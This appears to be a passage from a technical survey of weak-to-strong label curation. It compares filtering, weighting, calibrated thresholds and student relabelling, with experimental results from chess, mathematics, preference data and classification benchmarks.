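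Because OpenBookQA probably overlaps with the trust function's training data, SciQ and SocialIQA are a fairer test. Pooled over all eight students, random selection recovered 83% on these two benchmarks and the trust function recovered 99%. Selecting by confidence, a much simpler score, recovered 96% when the prompt included five worked examples. The trust function's average lead over this confidence score was about 0.2 points of accuracy on SciQ and SocialIQA, compared with 1.3 points on the three benchmarks that probably overlap. For knowledge questions, there is good evidence that filtering helps, but only weak evidence that it requires 100,000 gold labels.

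### Mathematics

For mathematics, Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained the trust function on MATH and used it to score the supervisors' solutions to OMNI-MATH problems. They then trained the students with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the student attempts a problem several times and is rewarded when its answer matches the label. They tested the students on AIME competition problems.

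Trust selection recovered between 89% and 92% of the improvement from training on gold labels in four pairings of supervisor and student. In one pairing, Qwen3-1.7B, which scored 4.3% on AIME, supervised Qwen3-4B. The student's score rose from 10.9% to 22.0%, compared with 19.6% for random selection and 22.9% for gold labels. In the other three pairings, trust selection beat random selection by less than one percentage point.

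Random selection was a stronger baseline here than it sounds. The random draw was weighted by the model's accuracy at each difficulty level, which takes gold labels to calculate. Earlier research had also found that Qwen models can improve at mathematics even with spurious rewards, so label quality may matter less for them.

To rule out the second explanation, the researchers trained a model from another family, Llama-3.1-8B, on labels from Gemma3-1B. The contrast was much sharper:

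| How the curators chose labels | Llama-3.1-8B on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| No training | 45.8 |
| At random | 43.0 |
| Supervisor's confidence | 41.3 |
| Supervisor's stated confidence | 44.2 |
| Neural trust function | 51.1 |
| Gold labels | 51.7 |

Every selection method except the trust function made the student worse than it was without training. This is probably the best evidence for the trust function, because training on just any labels did not improve the student, and the source and target were different datasets.

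A large enough external checker can match the trust function, though a curator who has one no longer depends on weak supervision alone. When a 72-billion-parameter reward model built for mathematics ranked the labels, Qwen3-4B reached 23.3%, higher than with either the trust function or gold labels. In a second pairing, the reward model was slightly behind the trust function, at 27.5% against 27.9%.

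### Chess

The chess data comes from Lichess, a free chess site that publishes more than six million puzzles. The model gets a text description of the position and must write the best move. Pretrained models often failed to write a valid move, so Uzunoğlu and colleagues first trained each supervisor on 10,000 gold-labelled puzzles. The students then trained on 50,000 selected puzzles.

Every untrained student scored zero, so recovery in this domain is the student's accuracy divided by the gold-trained student's accuracy. As a result, recovery looks flatteringly high, with random selection alone recovering between 70% and 96%.

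For Qwen3, four of the five students trained on trust-selected labels significantly outperformed gold-trained ones, even though their supervisor had solved only 6.9% of the test puzzles. A supervisor this weak is useful only with a huge pool of puzzles, because at 6.9% accuracy it would have to label about 690,000 to produce the roughly 47,600 correct labels in the selected set.

The larger OLMo2 students fell well short of gold training. The 7B model reached 41.2%, compared with 52.9% for gold training, and the 13B model reached 41.5%, compared with 54.5%. These are recoveries of 78% and 76%, but the students closed only about half the gap between their supervisor, which scored 28.5%, and gold training. Wrong labels are unlikely to be the main reason, because purity was 93%, and replacing random labels, most of them presumably wrong, with this much cleaner set added only three to four points.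 The puzzles that OLMo2-1B can solve may not contain enough of what a larger model needs to learn, but the control experiments covered only Qwen3, so the cause is uncertain.

Replacing the trust function with measures of confidence gave mixed results. Ranking by the supervisor's token probabilities scored higher than the trust function for Qwen3-4B (36.9% against 35.4%) but nearly seven points lower for Qwen3-14B. Stated confidence did worse than random selection for four of the five Qwen3 students.

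### Turning each student into the next supervisor

A student that outperforms its supervisor can label data for a larger student. Uzunoğlu and colleagues tried this in chess, starting with Qwen3-0.6B as the supervisor and moving through larger models in the family up to Qwen3-14B. At each step, the new supervisor labelled puzzles, a trust function filtered them, and the next student trained on the puzzles that remained.

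| Training of Qwen3-14B | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One step from Qwen3-0.6B, random selection | 38.1 |
| Chain, random selection | 39.1 |
| Gold labels | 40.0 |
| One step from Qwen3-0.6B, trust selection | 44.1 |
| One step from Qwen3-8B, trust selection | 46.1 |
| Chain, trust selection | 48.2 |

Filtering accounts for most of the improvement. It added 6 points in a single step, and the chain added another 4.1. A single step with a better supervisor, Qwen3-8B, achieved about half of that second gain. Chaining without filtering added only one point, presumably because each student passed on the errors it had learned.

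The chain still requires gold labels. A trust function depends on one particular model's activations, so each new supervisor needs its own, trained on gold labels. Uzunoğlu and colleagues chose chess because the Lichess collection was large enough to supply these labels. They ran the chain only on chess, so it is unclear whether the gains would continue where gold labels are scarcer.

### Why weak labels sometimes beat gold ones

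It seems odd that a student could learn more from labels that are 95% correct than from fully correct ones. Either the labels or the choice of puzzles could explain this, since the gold-trained students did not get the same puzzles. Two control experiments separate these explanations.

Lichess rates each puzzle by treating every attempt as a game between the player and the puzzle. The trust function favoured puzzles with low ratings, which are easier. To test whether choosing easy puzzles was enough to get cleaner labels, the researchers drew a random set with the same spread of ratings as the puzzles the function selected. They report that its purity was about the same as that of an ordinary random set.

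The second control keeps the selected puzzles and replaces the supervisor's moves with gold ones. This changes only 4.7% of the labels.

| Puzzles | Labels | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Weak | 22.1 | 27.0 | 33.7 | 38.1 |
| Random, matched for difficulty | Weak | 24.8 | 29.7 | 32.7 | 35.9 |
| Trust-selected | Weak | 25.4 | 35.4 | 38.0 | 44.1 |
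| Trust-selected | Gold | 24.8 | 35.3 | 36.2 | 43.6 |
| Not selected | Gold | 23.0 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 39.9 |

Easy puzzles account for 2.7 of the 3.3 points gained over random selection for the smallest student in the table, and about a third of the gain for Qwen3-4B. For the two largest students, matching the difficulty made results slightly worse. Larger students need correct labels and don't benefit from easy puzzles with mostly wrong answers.

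For Qwen3-14B, most of the advantage over gold training came from the choice of puzzles, as the bottom two rows show. The model scored 3.7 points higher with gold labels on the selected puzzles than with gold labels on the unselected ones. Replacing those gold labels with the supervisor's own moves added only another 0.5, and the weak labels on the selected puzzles were nearly as good as gold. Someone with gold labels could therefore have had most of the same benefit by choosing puzzles in the same way. However, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B did slightly worse with gold labels on the selected puzzles than on the unselected ones.

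Neither control shows what makes the selected puzzles better. The missing experiment is to train Qwen3-14B on easy puzzles with gold labels but no trust function. If it did equally well, difficulty would explain the improvement, and the first control would not have shown this because the labels were too noisy.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues suggest that gradient similarity is another factor. An example's gradient gives the direction in which training on it changes the student's weights, and they found that these directions were more alike for trust-selected puzzles than for other selections. That could make learning more efficient, but it could also just be a side effect of choosing puzzles that resemble one another.

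The supervisor's own moves bring a small extra benefit because some of the moves counted as wrong are good. The researchers used Stockfish, a chess engine far stronger than any human, to compare the trusted "wrong" moves with the gold moves, and it often rated the supervisor's choice higher. They also report that 66.1% of the retained moves led to a winning mate. Lichess's notes on the data suggest why. Each puzzle normally has only one good move, but a mate in one can have several solutions, and an exact comparison with the listed solution marks the other checkmates as errors.

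Some of these differences may also be noise. Qwen3-1.7B scored 27.4% after training on 25,000 trust-selected puzzles and 25.4% after training on 50,000, so students can differ by two points even when extra data doesn't help. The significance tests account for chance in the choice of test questions, but not for variation between training runs.

The preference for easy examples also appeared in mathematics. Problems in the easiest band made up 12% of the OMNI-MATH pool but 57% of the labels kept for Qwen3-1.7B, while problems rated 4 or higher made up 67% of the pool but 12% of the labels kept. The trust function was also least reliable on these harder problems, where a curator would most want its help. About 20% of the labels it kept for them were correct, compared with 80% in the easiest band.

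### What a trust function needs

The source dataset has to resemble the target in format. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained a trust function on chess and applied it to multiple-choice questions, AUC fell to 0.56, barely better than guessing. They also trained a general-purpose version on about a million of the supervisor's next-token predictions on ordinary text, each marked right or wrong, but it was not reliable either. A curator with a new kind of task therefore has to find or create gold labels in that format before using the method.

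The chess score was already useful with 1,000 gold labels, but its AUC was best with 50,000, as many as the gold-trained students had. A curator with 50,000 gold labels for the target task could train the student on them directly. The method makes more sense when gold labels already exist for an easier or better-studied task, as they did for MATH and GSM8K.

The classifier also needs access to the supervisor's activations, which rules out human labellers and commercial models that return only text. For those supervisors, a curator would have to train a classifier on the written answers instead, losing the signal that made this one work.

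## Dropping doubtful labels or lowering their weight

Once each weak label has a reliability score $s_i$, the curator has to decide how much the label should count in training. Filtering keeps only the labels that reach a threshold $\theta$. Weighting keeps every label but multiplies its loss by a number $g(s_i)$ that rises with the score:

$$\text{filtering: } w_i = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s_i \ge \theta\\ 0 & \text{if } s_i<\theta\end{cases} \qquad\qquad \text{weighting: } w_i = g(s_i),\quad 0\le g(s_i)\le 1$$

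Filtering is therefore a special case of weighting, with 0 and 1 as the only weights. Either way, the student minimises the weighted loss given earlier, divided here by the total weight instead of the number of examples:

$$\frac{1}{\sum_i w_i}\sum_i w_i\,\ell\big(f(x_i),\tilde y_i\big).$$

Dividing the weighted loss by the sum of the weights keeps the size of the updates comparable. If a curator divides by the number of examples instead, and the weights average 0.3, the gradients shrink to about a third of their size. With a plain optimiser, this has the same effect as lowering the learning rate, which can make a weighting scheme look better or worse than it is.

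A doubtful label can have zero weight while its text stays in the training data. In the biology experiments by Chan and colleagues, the loss leaves out the label of a doubtful reasoning step, but the step stays in the chain so that the student still has it as context for later steps.

### Sample size, noise and surviving errors

Suppose a supervisor gives 1,000 yes-or-no labels. It is right 90% of the time on half of the examples and 60% of the time on the other half, and the scores match these rates exactly. Three quantities measure how curation changes this set.

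The first quantity is the effective sample size, $n_{\text{eff}} = (\sum w_i)^2 / \sum w_i^2$, which is the number of equally weighted examples that would give an equally steady average. When the examples are about equally noisy, the variance of the average gradient is proportional to $1/n_{\text{eff}}$, so a smaller effective sample size makes the direction of the student's updates more random. The second quantity is the share of the total weight that falls on wrong labels.

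The third combines the other two. Early in training, a flipped yes-or-no label pulls the student in the opposite direction from the correct one. Labels with accuracy $p$ therefore have an average pull of $2p-1$ times that of correct labels: 0.8 for the better half here and 0.2 for the worse half. Dividing the total pull by the noise gives a signal-to-noise ratio:

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i(2p_i-1)}{\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}}$$

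| Treatment | Weight on better half | Weight on worse half | Effective sample size | Weight on wrong labels | Signal-to-noise (untreated = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 25% | 1.00 |
| Filtering | 1 | 0 | 500 | 10% | 1.13 |
| Weight = $p$ | 0.9 | 0.6 | 962 | 22% | 1.10 |
| Weight = $2p-1$ | 0.8 | 0.2 | 735 | 16% | 1.17 |

The ratio is highest when the weights are proportional to $2p-1$, which gives no weight to a label that is no better than a coin flip. But the advantage over filtering is only about 3% in this example. If the errors are random and the scores are accurate, using either method matters much more than which one is chosen.

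When label errors are systematic, the share of weight on wrong labels matters more than the effective sample size, and filtering reduces that share more than reweighting does. Filtering also tolerates badly calibrated scores, which would distort the weights used in reweighting.

Filtering can leave too little data to train on. In the chess experiments by Uzunoğlu and colleagues, Qwen3-4B trained on different numbers of the most trusted puzzles. It solved almost none of the test puzzles after training on 500 puzzles, but solved 5.8% after training on 5,000 and 30.2% after 10,000. Gold labels did no better at the smallest size, so cleaner labels would not have helped there. However, training on a filtered set takes less compute than weighting, which uses as much compute on a label with a weight of 0.01 as on one with a weight of 1.

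### The first direct comparison

In June 2024, Guo and Yang tested both methods on the same weak labels, using four datasets: HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage), MMLU, ETHICS (judging whether someone's behaviour is acceptable) and GSM8K (school mathematics). The four supervisor-student pairs were made up of Llama and Mistral models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

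For filtering, they used the entropy cut described earlier, which keeps half of the questions. For weighting, they gave each answer its own weight, based on the share $p_k$ of prompts that produced answer $k$:

$$w_k = \frac{e^{p_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{p_j/T}}, \qquad T = 0.2$$

A unanimous answer gets a weight of 1. In an example with the answers 2%, 5%, 10%, 10% and 5%, the weights are 0.42 each for "5%" and "10%" and 0.16 for "2%". Unlike filtering, which accepts or rejects a whole question, the weighting formula can also give a common answer more weight than a rare answer to the same question.

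The results for Llama2-7B supervising Llama3-8B on HellaSwag were striking:

| Treatment | Accuracy | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated weak labels | 78.6% | −16.5% |
| Filtered | 86.1% | 66.7% |
| Weighted | 84.8% | 51.8% |
| Filtered, size-matched | 84.1% | 44.2% |
| Weighted, size-matched | 82.2% | 22.8% |

Part of the gain came from having more data. The untreated student was trained on each question once, but the extra prompts gave the other students several versions of each. In the size-matched rows, the other students were trained on a sample with as many examples as the untreated student had. After this correction, filtering keeps about three-quarters of its gain and weighting keeps a little over half.

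Averaging accuracy over the four model pairs gives a less dramatic picture:

| | HellaSwag | MMLU | ETHICS | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 82.4 | 44.8 | 81.6 | 7.3 |
| Untreated weak labels | 82.7 | 49.7 | 67.0 | 7.1 |
| Filtered | 86.2 | 50.9 | 81.3 | 7.8 |
| Weighted | 85.6 | 52.3 | 80.6 | 8.4 |
| Filtered, size-matched | 84.1 | 50.5 | 81.6 | 7.7 |
| Weighted, size-matched | 82.4 | 52.6 | 74.1 | 7.7 |
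| Gold labels | 88.5 | 58.0 | 86.8 | 11.3 |

The largest improvement by far was on ETHICS, where the untreated students scored almost 15 points below their supervisors. Filtering raised them to their supervisors' level but not above it. On the other three datasets, the size-matched gains averaged only about one point for either method.

With equal amounts of data, filtering did better than weighting for all four model pairs on HellaSwag and ETHICS, but worse for all four on MMLU. One possible reason is that MMLU covers 57 subjects, so dropping half of its questions may remove material that the student needs.

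Filtering sometimes lowered PGR. When Llama2-7B supervised Mistral-7B on MMLU, filtering reduced it from 55.4% to 28.3%. Size-matched filtering gave 55.6%, so the drop seems to have come from training on more versions of the retained questions rather than from dropping the others. Llama2-7B answered only 40% of MMLU's test questions correctly, and the student may have seen many of its confident mistakes several times. On HellaSwag with Llama2-13B as the student, size-matched filtering lowered PGR from 20.5% to −1.1%, and size-matched weighting lowered it to −61.8%.

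The experiment didn't include a student trained on all the reordered and reworded questions with equal weights, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the reliability scores. Even the size-matched students saw answer options in varied orders, which alone could have made them less likely to favour a particular position.

### Weighting preference labels

More recent evidence favours weighting, at least for preferences between chatbot replies. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) trained a small model (OPT-125M or Qwen2.5-0.5B) on 30% of a set of human preferences and had it label the other 70%. The students trained mainly with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one.

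The small model gives each reply a score. If $\Delta$ is the difference between the two scores, the model's estimate that the higher-scoring reply is really the better one is $\sigma(\Delta) = 1/(1+e^{-\Delta})$, and the weight is

$$w = 2\sigma(\Delta) - 1.$$

This is the $2p-1$ weight from the worked example. A tie gets a weight of 0, a difference of 1 gets 0.46, and a difference of 3 gets 0.91.

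The researchers compared weighting with filtering on the helpfulness and harmlessness parts of an Anthropic dataset, separately and combined. The figures are the percentage of cases in which a separate reward model scored the student's reply after DPO higher than its reply before DPO.

| Supervisor and student | Data | Top 30% | Top 40% | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M, OPT-1.3B | Harmless | 72.3 | 70.5 | 72.9 |
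| | Helpful | 70.1 | 66.3 | 72.7 |
| | Both | 67.7 | 68.2 | 69.9 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, Qwen2.5-7B | Harmless | 70.6 | 69.1 | 72.0 |
| | Helpful | 58.7 | 60.2 | 70.8 |
| | Both | 71.3 | 70.4 | 75.2 |

Weighting beat keeping the top 30% in all six comparisons, by an average of 3.8 points. Without Qwen on the helpful data, the average lead is 2.1 points. Each score comes from a single training run. All the models trained for five passes over their data, so students given only 30% of the examples made less than a third as many updates. Weighting's advantage may therefore come partly from longer training.

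The results show that choosing a threshold by trial and error is awkward. On the combined data, keeping 40% was better for the OPT student and 30% for the Qwen student. On the helpful data, it was the other way round.

The shape of the weighting function matters too. With Qwen models, the weight $2\sigma(\Delta)-1$ averaged 72.7 over the three datasets, compared with 69.4 for $\sigma(\Delta)$, which never goes below one half, and 68.4 for the raw difference capped at 1. The cap gives full weight to any label to which the model assigns at least a 73% probability of being right, so a fairly doubtful label counts as much as a near-certain one.

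Afzali and colleagues also report that students trained on weighted labels beat students trained on unweighted labels in 16 of 18 comparisons across three training objectives. But the small models that produced the unweighted labels were trained differently and agreed with human preferences only 55% of the time on average, compared with 65% for the models behind the weighted labels. The students' better results could therefore come from weighting, from better labels, or from both.

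In their most surprising result, weighted students beat students trained on all the human labels in seven of eight comparisons. This is plausible because human preferences are noisy, but the result has a similar problem. The reward model compared each student with its own starting model, and the starting models had learned from different labels, so a student that started from a worse model had a weaker baseline to beat.

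### Weighting without choosing weights

Some training objectives give doubtful labels less influence without an explicit weight. One such objective trains the student on the supervisor's probabilities instead of its chosen answers. When the student gives "yes" and "no" equal probability, a 90% "yes" from the supervisor produces a gradient four times as large as a 60% "yes", the same ratio as with $2p-1$ weights. The two methods differ later in training, because a 90% target stops raising the student's probability of "yes" once it reaches 90%, while a weighted "yes" keeps raising it towards 100%.

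Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*, strengthen this effect by reversing the usual measure of mismatch. With $p_k$ as the supervisor's probability for answer $k$ and $q_k$ as the student's, the two versions are

$$\text{forward KL: } \sum_k p_k\log\frac{p_k}{q_k} \qquad\qquad \text{reverse KL: } \sum_k q_k\log\frac{p_k^{-1}}{q_k^{-1}}$$

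A 99% label has about 5 times as much influence on an undecided student as a 60% label under forward KL, and about 11 times as much under reverse KL. Reverse KL produced better students in most of the paper's experiments. But it gives confident mistakes the same extra influence, so it depends on the supervisor's more confident labels being right more often.

Some methods learn the weights during training. *LLM-Guided Co-Training for Text Classification* (2025) trains two networks together on labels from a large language model and adjusts the weights as they train. On a set of questions sorted by topic, correct labels tended to end up with higher weights than wrong ones, although the weights of the two groups overlapped. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) combines learned weights with a confidence threshold, which selects the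 data that guide the weighting.

### Weights that depend on the student

A wrong label does more damage if it contradicts something the student already has right. Iliopoulos, Kontonis and colleagues (2022), in *Weighted Distillation with Unlabeled Examples*, built this into a formula for ordinary distillation, in which a large model labels data for a smaller one. If $p(x)$ is the chance that the label is wrong, the weight is

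$$w(x) = \frac{1}{1+p(x)\,(d(x)-1)}, \qquad d(x) = \frac{\text{student's loss on the wrong label}}{\text{student's loss on the true label}}$$

Suppose a label has a 30% chance of being wrong and the student gives 80% probability to the true answer and 20% to the wrong one. Its loss is 0.22 on the true label and 1.61 on the wrong one, so $d$ is about 7.2 and the weight is 0.35. The average loss on the noisy label is $0.7\times0.22 + 0.3\times1.61 = 0.64$. Multiplying by 0.35 gives 0.22, the student's loss on the true label.

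If the student shares the supervisor's mistake and assigns 80% probability to the wrong answer, the same calculation gives a weight of 1.35. This weight would be correct on average, but when the label is wrong, it would push the student further into the error. Iliopoulos and colleagues therefore cap all weights at 1.

Estimating $p(x)$ and $d(x)$ requires a small set of gold labels. For each new example, the method finds the gold-labelled examples on which the supervisor and the student had the most similar confidence and averages their results. Estimating them once, after the student's initial training on gold data, was good enough in the experiments. But examples with the same two confidence levels get the same weight, so the method can't single out a confident error that both models share.

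Li and Cai show that weighting by accuracy can also go wrong when a curator blends labels from several supervisors. In their linear setting, they prove that training on the most accurate blend can leave the student with an avoidable error arbitrarily many times larger than training on the blend that is best for the student. This happens when accuracy-based weighting discards a supervisor for large errors that the student would not have inherited.

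Unlabelled data can't always determine the best weights for combining supervisors. In one example with two supervisors, each supervisor's outputs are the same in two possible worlds, but the best weights are 5/8 and 3/8 in one world and 3/8 and 5/8 in the other. Gold labels can determine which weights are right, and the number needed depends on how many differences between the supervisors remain unresolved, not on the size of the student.

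### Setting the threshold with gold labels

Most of these studies set the threshold by retention rate, such as the most certain half. Raising the threshold usually makes the labels cleaner, as *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) found in the first stage of its two-stage filter, but a retention rate doesn't tell the curator how many errors remain. Uzunoğlu and colleagues describe a procedure that starts from a tolerable error rate $\alpha$ instead:

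1. Draw a random sample from the pool of weakly labelled examples and obtain gold labels for it. This is the calibration set, and the curator must not have used it to train the score.
2. Pick a threshold $\theta$. Count the calibration examples that reach it, $n$, and the share of them with wrong weak labels, $\hat r$.
3. Add a safety margin for the chance that the sample was lucky:

$$U = \hat r + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

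4. Accept the threshold if $U \le \alpha$. Among the acceptable thresholds, use the lowest, because it keeps the most data.

The margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average. If the threshold is fixed in advance, the true error rate is at most $U$ with probability at least $1-\delta$.

For a target of 10% and $\delta = 0.05$, the margin must be at most 10% even if the sample contains no errors, so $n$ must be at least $\ln(20)/(2\times0.1^2)\approx 150$. With 500 selected examples, the margin is 5.5%, so the observed error rate can be at most about 4.5%.

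| Selected calibration examples | Safety margin | Most errors allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 10.0% | 0 |
| 300 | 7.1% | 8 |
| 500 | 5.5% | 22 |
| 1,000 | 3.9% | 61 |
| 2,000 | 2.7% | 145 |

These numbers count only the examples that pass the threshold. If one in six passes, 500 selected examples require about 3,000 gold labels.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a loose bound because it applies to any bounded quantity. Labels are either right or wrong, so a curator can use the exact binomial distribution instead. Then 29 selected examples with no errors are enough for the same guarantee, since $0.9^{29}$ is just under 0.05, and 500 examples can contain about 38 errors instead of 22.

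Trying many thresholds weakens the guarantee. Each one has up to a 5% chance of passing when its true error rate is too high, and a curator who searches for the lowest passing threshold is more likely to pick one that passed by chance. The standard correction divides $\delta$ by the number of thresholds tried. With 20 thresholds, the minimum under Hoeffding's inequality rises from 150 error-free examples to 300, and a sample of 500 can contain at most 11 errors.

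In their published test, Uzunoğlu and colleagues used 3,000 gold-labelled chess puzzles for calibration and set both $\alpha$ and $\delta$ to 0.1. The procedure selected a trust-score threshold of 0.895, which retained 16.1% of the pool, and the error rate among the retained labels stayed below 10%. But they tried every distinct score in the calibration set as a threshold, about 3,000 in all, without correcting for the search. With the correction, the lowest value of $U$ was about 15%, so no threshold would have qualified.

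They suggest two remedies. The first is to try fewer thresholds, for example 100. That would not have been enough here with Hoeffding's inequality, because the lowest $U$ would still have been above 12%. With the exact binomial calculation, the chosen selection, which had about 474 calibration puzzles and at most 24 errors, would have passed even after correcting for 100 thresholds.

The second remedy is to split the calibration set, choose a threshold on one part and test only that threshold on the other. This needs no correction but leaves fewer examples for the test. With half of the chess puzzles, about 237 would pass the same threshold, and under Hoeffding's inequality, the observed error rate could be at most 3%.

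Even a valid guarantee covers only the average error rate of the retained labels, and only in the pool that the calibration set came from. Retained labels with an overall error rate of 8% can still be mostly wrong on a small group of difficult examples.

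## Replacing weak labels with the strong student's own answers

Filtering discards a question along with its doubtful label, but relabelling keeps the question. When the new labels come from the strong student, the basic loop is short:

1. Train the student on the weak labels.
2. Have the trained student label the same examples again.
3. Train a fresh copy of the original pretrained model on the new labels. Repeat steps 2 and 3 if another round seems worthwhile.

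The third step starts from the original model because the trained student has already learned some of the supervisor's errors, and more training on its own answers would do little to remove them.

The loop can improve the labels if the student is already more accurate than its supervisor. Let $u$ be the share of examples on which the student corrects a wrong label, and $v$ the share on which it replaces a correct label with a wrong one. Label accuracy then changes by $u-v$. If 70% of the weak labels are correct and the student is right on 80% of the same examples, it might correct 15% of the labels and introduce errors in 5%. EleutherAI points out that a second student that copied the new labels perfectly would be no worse than the first, and in practice it may copy fewer of the errors.

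But the remaining errors are harder to remove because they all come from the first student, and an identical model can learn to reproduce them. Some of the supervisor's errors were random, but most of the errors left after relabelling are probably systematic.

The auxiliary confidence loss that Burns and colleagues used is a milder form of relabelling, which happens during training. The student learns from a blend of two labels:

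$$(1-\alpha)\,\tilde y+\alpha\,\hat y$$

Here $\tilde y$ is the supervisor's probability of "yes", and $\hat y$ is 1 if the student currently leans towards "yes" and 0 if it doesn't. With the usual $\alpha=0.5$, a weak label of 0.3 and a student that leans towards "yes" give a target of 0.65. At this setting, the target always falls on the student's side of 0.5 unless the supervisor is completely certain of the opposite answer. But the weak label keeps some influence throughout training, whereas the full loop uses it only in the first round.

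### Drift towards the most salient pattern

Each round of relabelling moves the student further from the original labels. After many rounds, EleutherAI expects the student to converge on the function most salient to it (the one it can represent most easily), even if that function is unrelated to the task. Suppose the task is to judge whether a chatbot's answers are correct. If the student more easily recognises answers that agree with the user, and such answers are often correct, its first labels may reflect both properties. The next student may then learn agreement more strongly than correctness.

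If the student's own answers replaced every weak label, the process would resemble unsupervised elicitation, in which a model labels data without any outside labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) tested its method on pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. The researchers asked Llama 70B only which poem was better, and the resulting labels were no more accurate than random guesses. The model had no way to discover such an arbitrary preference by itself, but weak labels could have conveyed it, even with many errors.

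A salient but irrelevant pattern can also mislead a model on a task it can do. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) reports that adding a sycophancy feature to GSM8K math problems lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 points. A punctuation feature usually changed accuracy by less than five points, and a grammatical-tense feature by less than two. The researchers suspect that sycophancy is more salient to the model than the other two features. They also found that most methods labelled examples by the most salient feature even when prompted to use a different one.

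These methods have no weak labels to tie them to the intended task, so one or two rounds of relabelling are probably less dangerous than their results suggest. But they still show that a model's labels can be consistent with one another and answer the wrong question.

### EleutherAI's open-model experiments

EleutherAI tested the loop with Qwen1.5-0.5B as the supervisor and Llama 3 8B as the student, and found no consistent benefit. Its report is undated, but the work is from mid-2024, because Meta released Llama 3 in April of that year and EleutherAI's code was public by July.

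The researchers used 25 classification datasets, most of them from the 2023 experiments by Burns and colleagues. On four of these, the supervisor, student and ceiling all had an AUC above 0.999, so there was no gap to recover. On the other 21, plain training on the weak labels always gave a positive PGR, calculated from AUC. The researchers then tested whether any further step could raise it.

In the first attempt, the student relabelled its training set, and the researchers trained a fresh copy of Llama 3 on the new labels, then repeated the process. Neither round consistently improved on the original student.

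Next, they trained the student on predictions from simple classifiers instead of the supervisor's labels. They fitted two classifiers, logistic regression and an average over the 50 nearest neighbours, to predict the weak labels from the pretrained Llama model's activations halfway through its 32 layers. This method was meant to rely more on patterns already in the strong model while still using every example. It worked poorly on many datasets and only occasionally beat plain training.

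Averaging over more than 50 neighbours smooths away more of the supervisor's individual labels, so the predictions rely more on broad patterns in the activations. As the number of neighbours rose, the predictions gradually improved on a few datasets but steadily got worse on most.

The researchers also used the classifiers as filters, dropping the 10% of examples on which the classifier disagreed most strongly with the weak label. They tried a third filter, TopoFilter, which uses a nearest-neighbour graph. On seven datasets, its first stage alone removed more than 10% of the data. All three filters did worse than training on all the data. The classifiers may have learned the supervisor's systematic errors, and so disagreed with correct labels rather than wrong ones.

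Changes to the training objective did slightly better. The auxiliary confidence loss beat ordinary training on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the average improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.135 in a paired t-test). Penalising uncertain predictions was not convincingly better than ordinary training, and neither was training the student only on examples it was unsure about.

EleutherAI concludes that plain training may already bring out nearly everything the strong model knows about these tasks. If so, relabelling cannot add anything, and the model can close the remaining gap to the ceiling only by learning from gold labels. The researchers caution that larger models might behave differently, since Burns and colleagues found that the confidence loss helped most when the student was much stronger than its supervisor.

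Two details of the design may also have hidden a benefit of relabelling. Except when testing other objectives, the researchers trained with the confidence loss at $\alpha=0.5$, so the "plain" student was already learning partly from its own predictions. And the student relabelled the same examples it had trained on, so it would probably repeat any wrong labels it had memorised.

### Relabelling only the questions the student can answer

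A curator doesn't have to replace every label. Some methods relabel only the hard questions that a filter would discard, and others combine the weak label and the student's prediction into one estimated probability. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Hao Lang, Fei Huang and Yongbin Li of Alibaba, published online in November 2025) uses the student's own label only when a classifier predicts that the student knows the answer.

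The classifier estimates P(IK), the probability that "I know". Training it requires gold labels, but these can come from another dataset, which was ARC in the main experiments. The student answers each ARC question, the researchers mark the answer right or wrong, and the model learns to predict from the question whether the answer was right. The same model learns the target task at the same time, with a separate output for each task.

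If P(IK) is above 0.8 for a target question, the student trains on its own answer. Otherwise it trains on a smoothed version of the weak label:

$$\ell_{\text{smooth}}(x)=\alpha\,\ell(x)+(1-\alpha)\sum_j a_j\,\ell(x_j), \qquad a_j=\frac{e^{z\cdot z_j/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{z\cdot z_k/\tau}}$$

Here $\ell(x)$ is the weak label, and the sum is a weighted average of the labels in the current batch of 32 examples. Each label in the average is the student's own where P(IK) is high and the weak label where it is low. The vectors $z$ and $z_j$ are the student's internal representations of the examples, so similar examples get more weight. The temperature $\tau$, set to 0.1, controls how heavily the average weights the closest examples.

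The researchers set $\alpha=0.9$, so neighbours contribute only a tenth of the final label. If the weak label gives "yes" a probability of 0.46 and all the neighbours say "yes", the smoothed label is $0.9\times0.46+0.1=0.514$, which changes the answer to "yes". A weak label of 0.40 would rise only to 0.46, so the answer would stay "no". Smoothing can therefore reverse a label only if the supervisor was almost undecided, and it can't correct confident errors.

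The experiments used Qwen-14B as the student and three datasets converted to yes-or-no questions: SciQ, BoolQ (reading comprehension) and CosmosQA (commonsense reasoning about short passages). The table gives PGR in percent and includes the best of five alternative training objectives for each dataset.

| Supervisor | Method | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Plain training | 46.0 | 3.9 | 21.4 |
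| | Best alternative objective | 61.0 | 5.5 | 30.7 |
| | Selective relabelling | 64.8 | 14.9 | 35.2 |
| Qwen-1.8B | Plain training | 44.8 | 17.6 | 21.2 |
| | Best alternative objective | 60.4 | 40.1 | 36.1 |
| | Selective relabelling | 70.8 | 40.7 | 44.6 |

Selective relabelling had the highest PGR in all six cases. On SciQ with the GPT-2 supervisor, it raised accuracy from 77.9% with plain training to 83.3%, against a ceiling of 93.4%. It beat the best alternative by a smaller margin, averaging 1.1 points of accuracy across the six cases.

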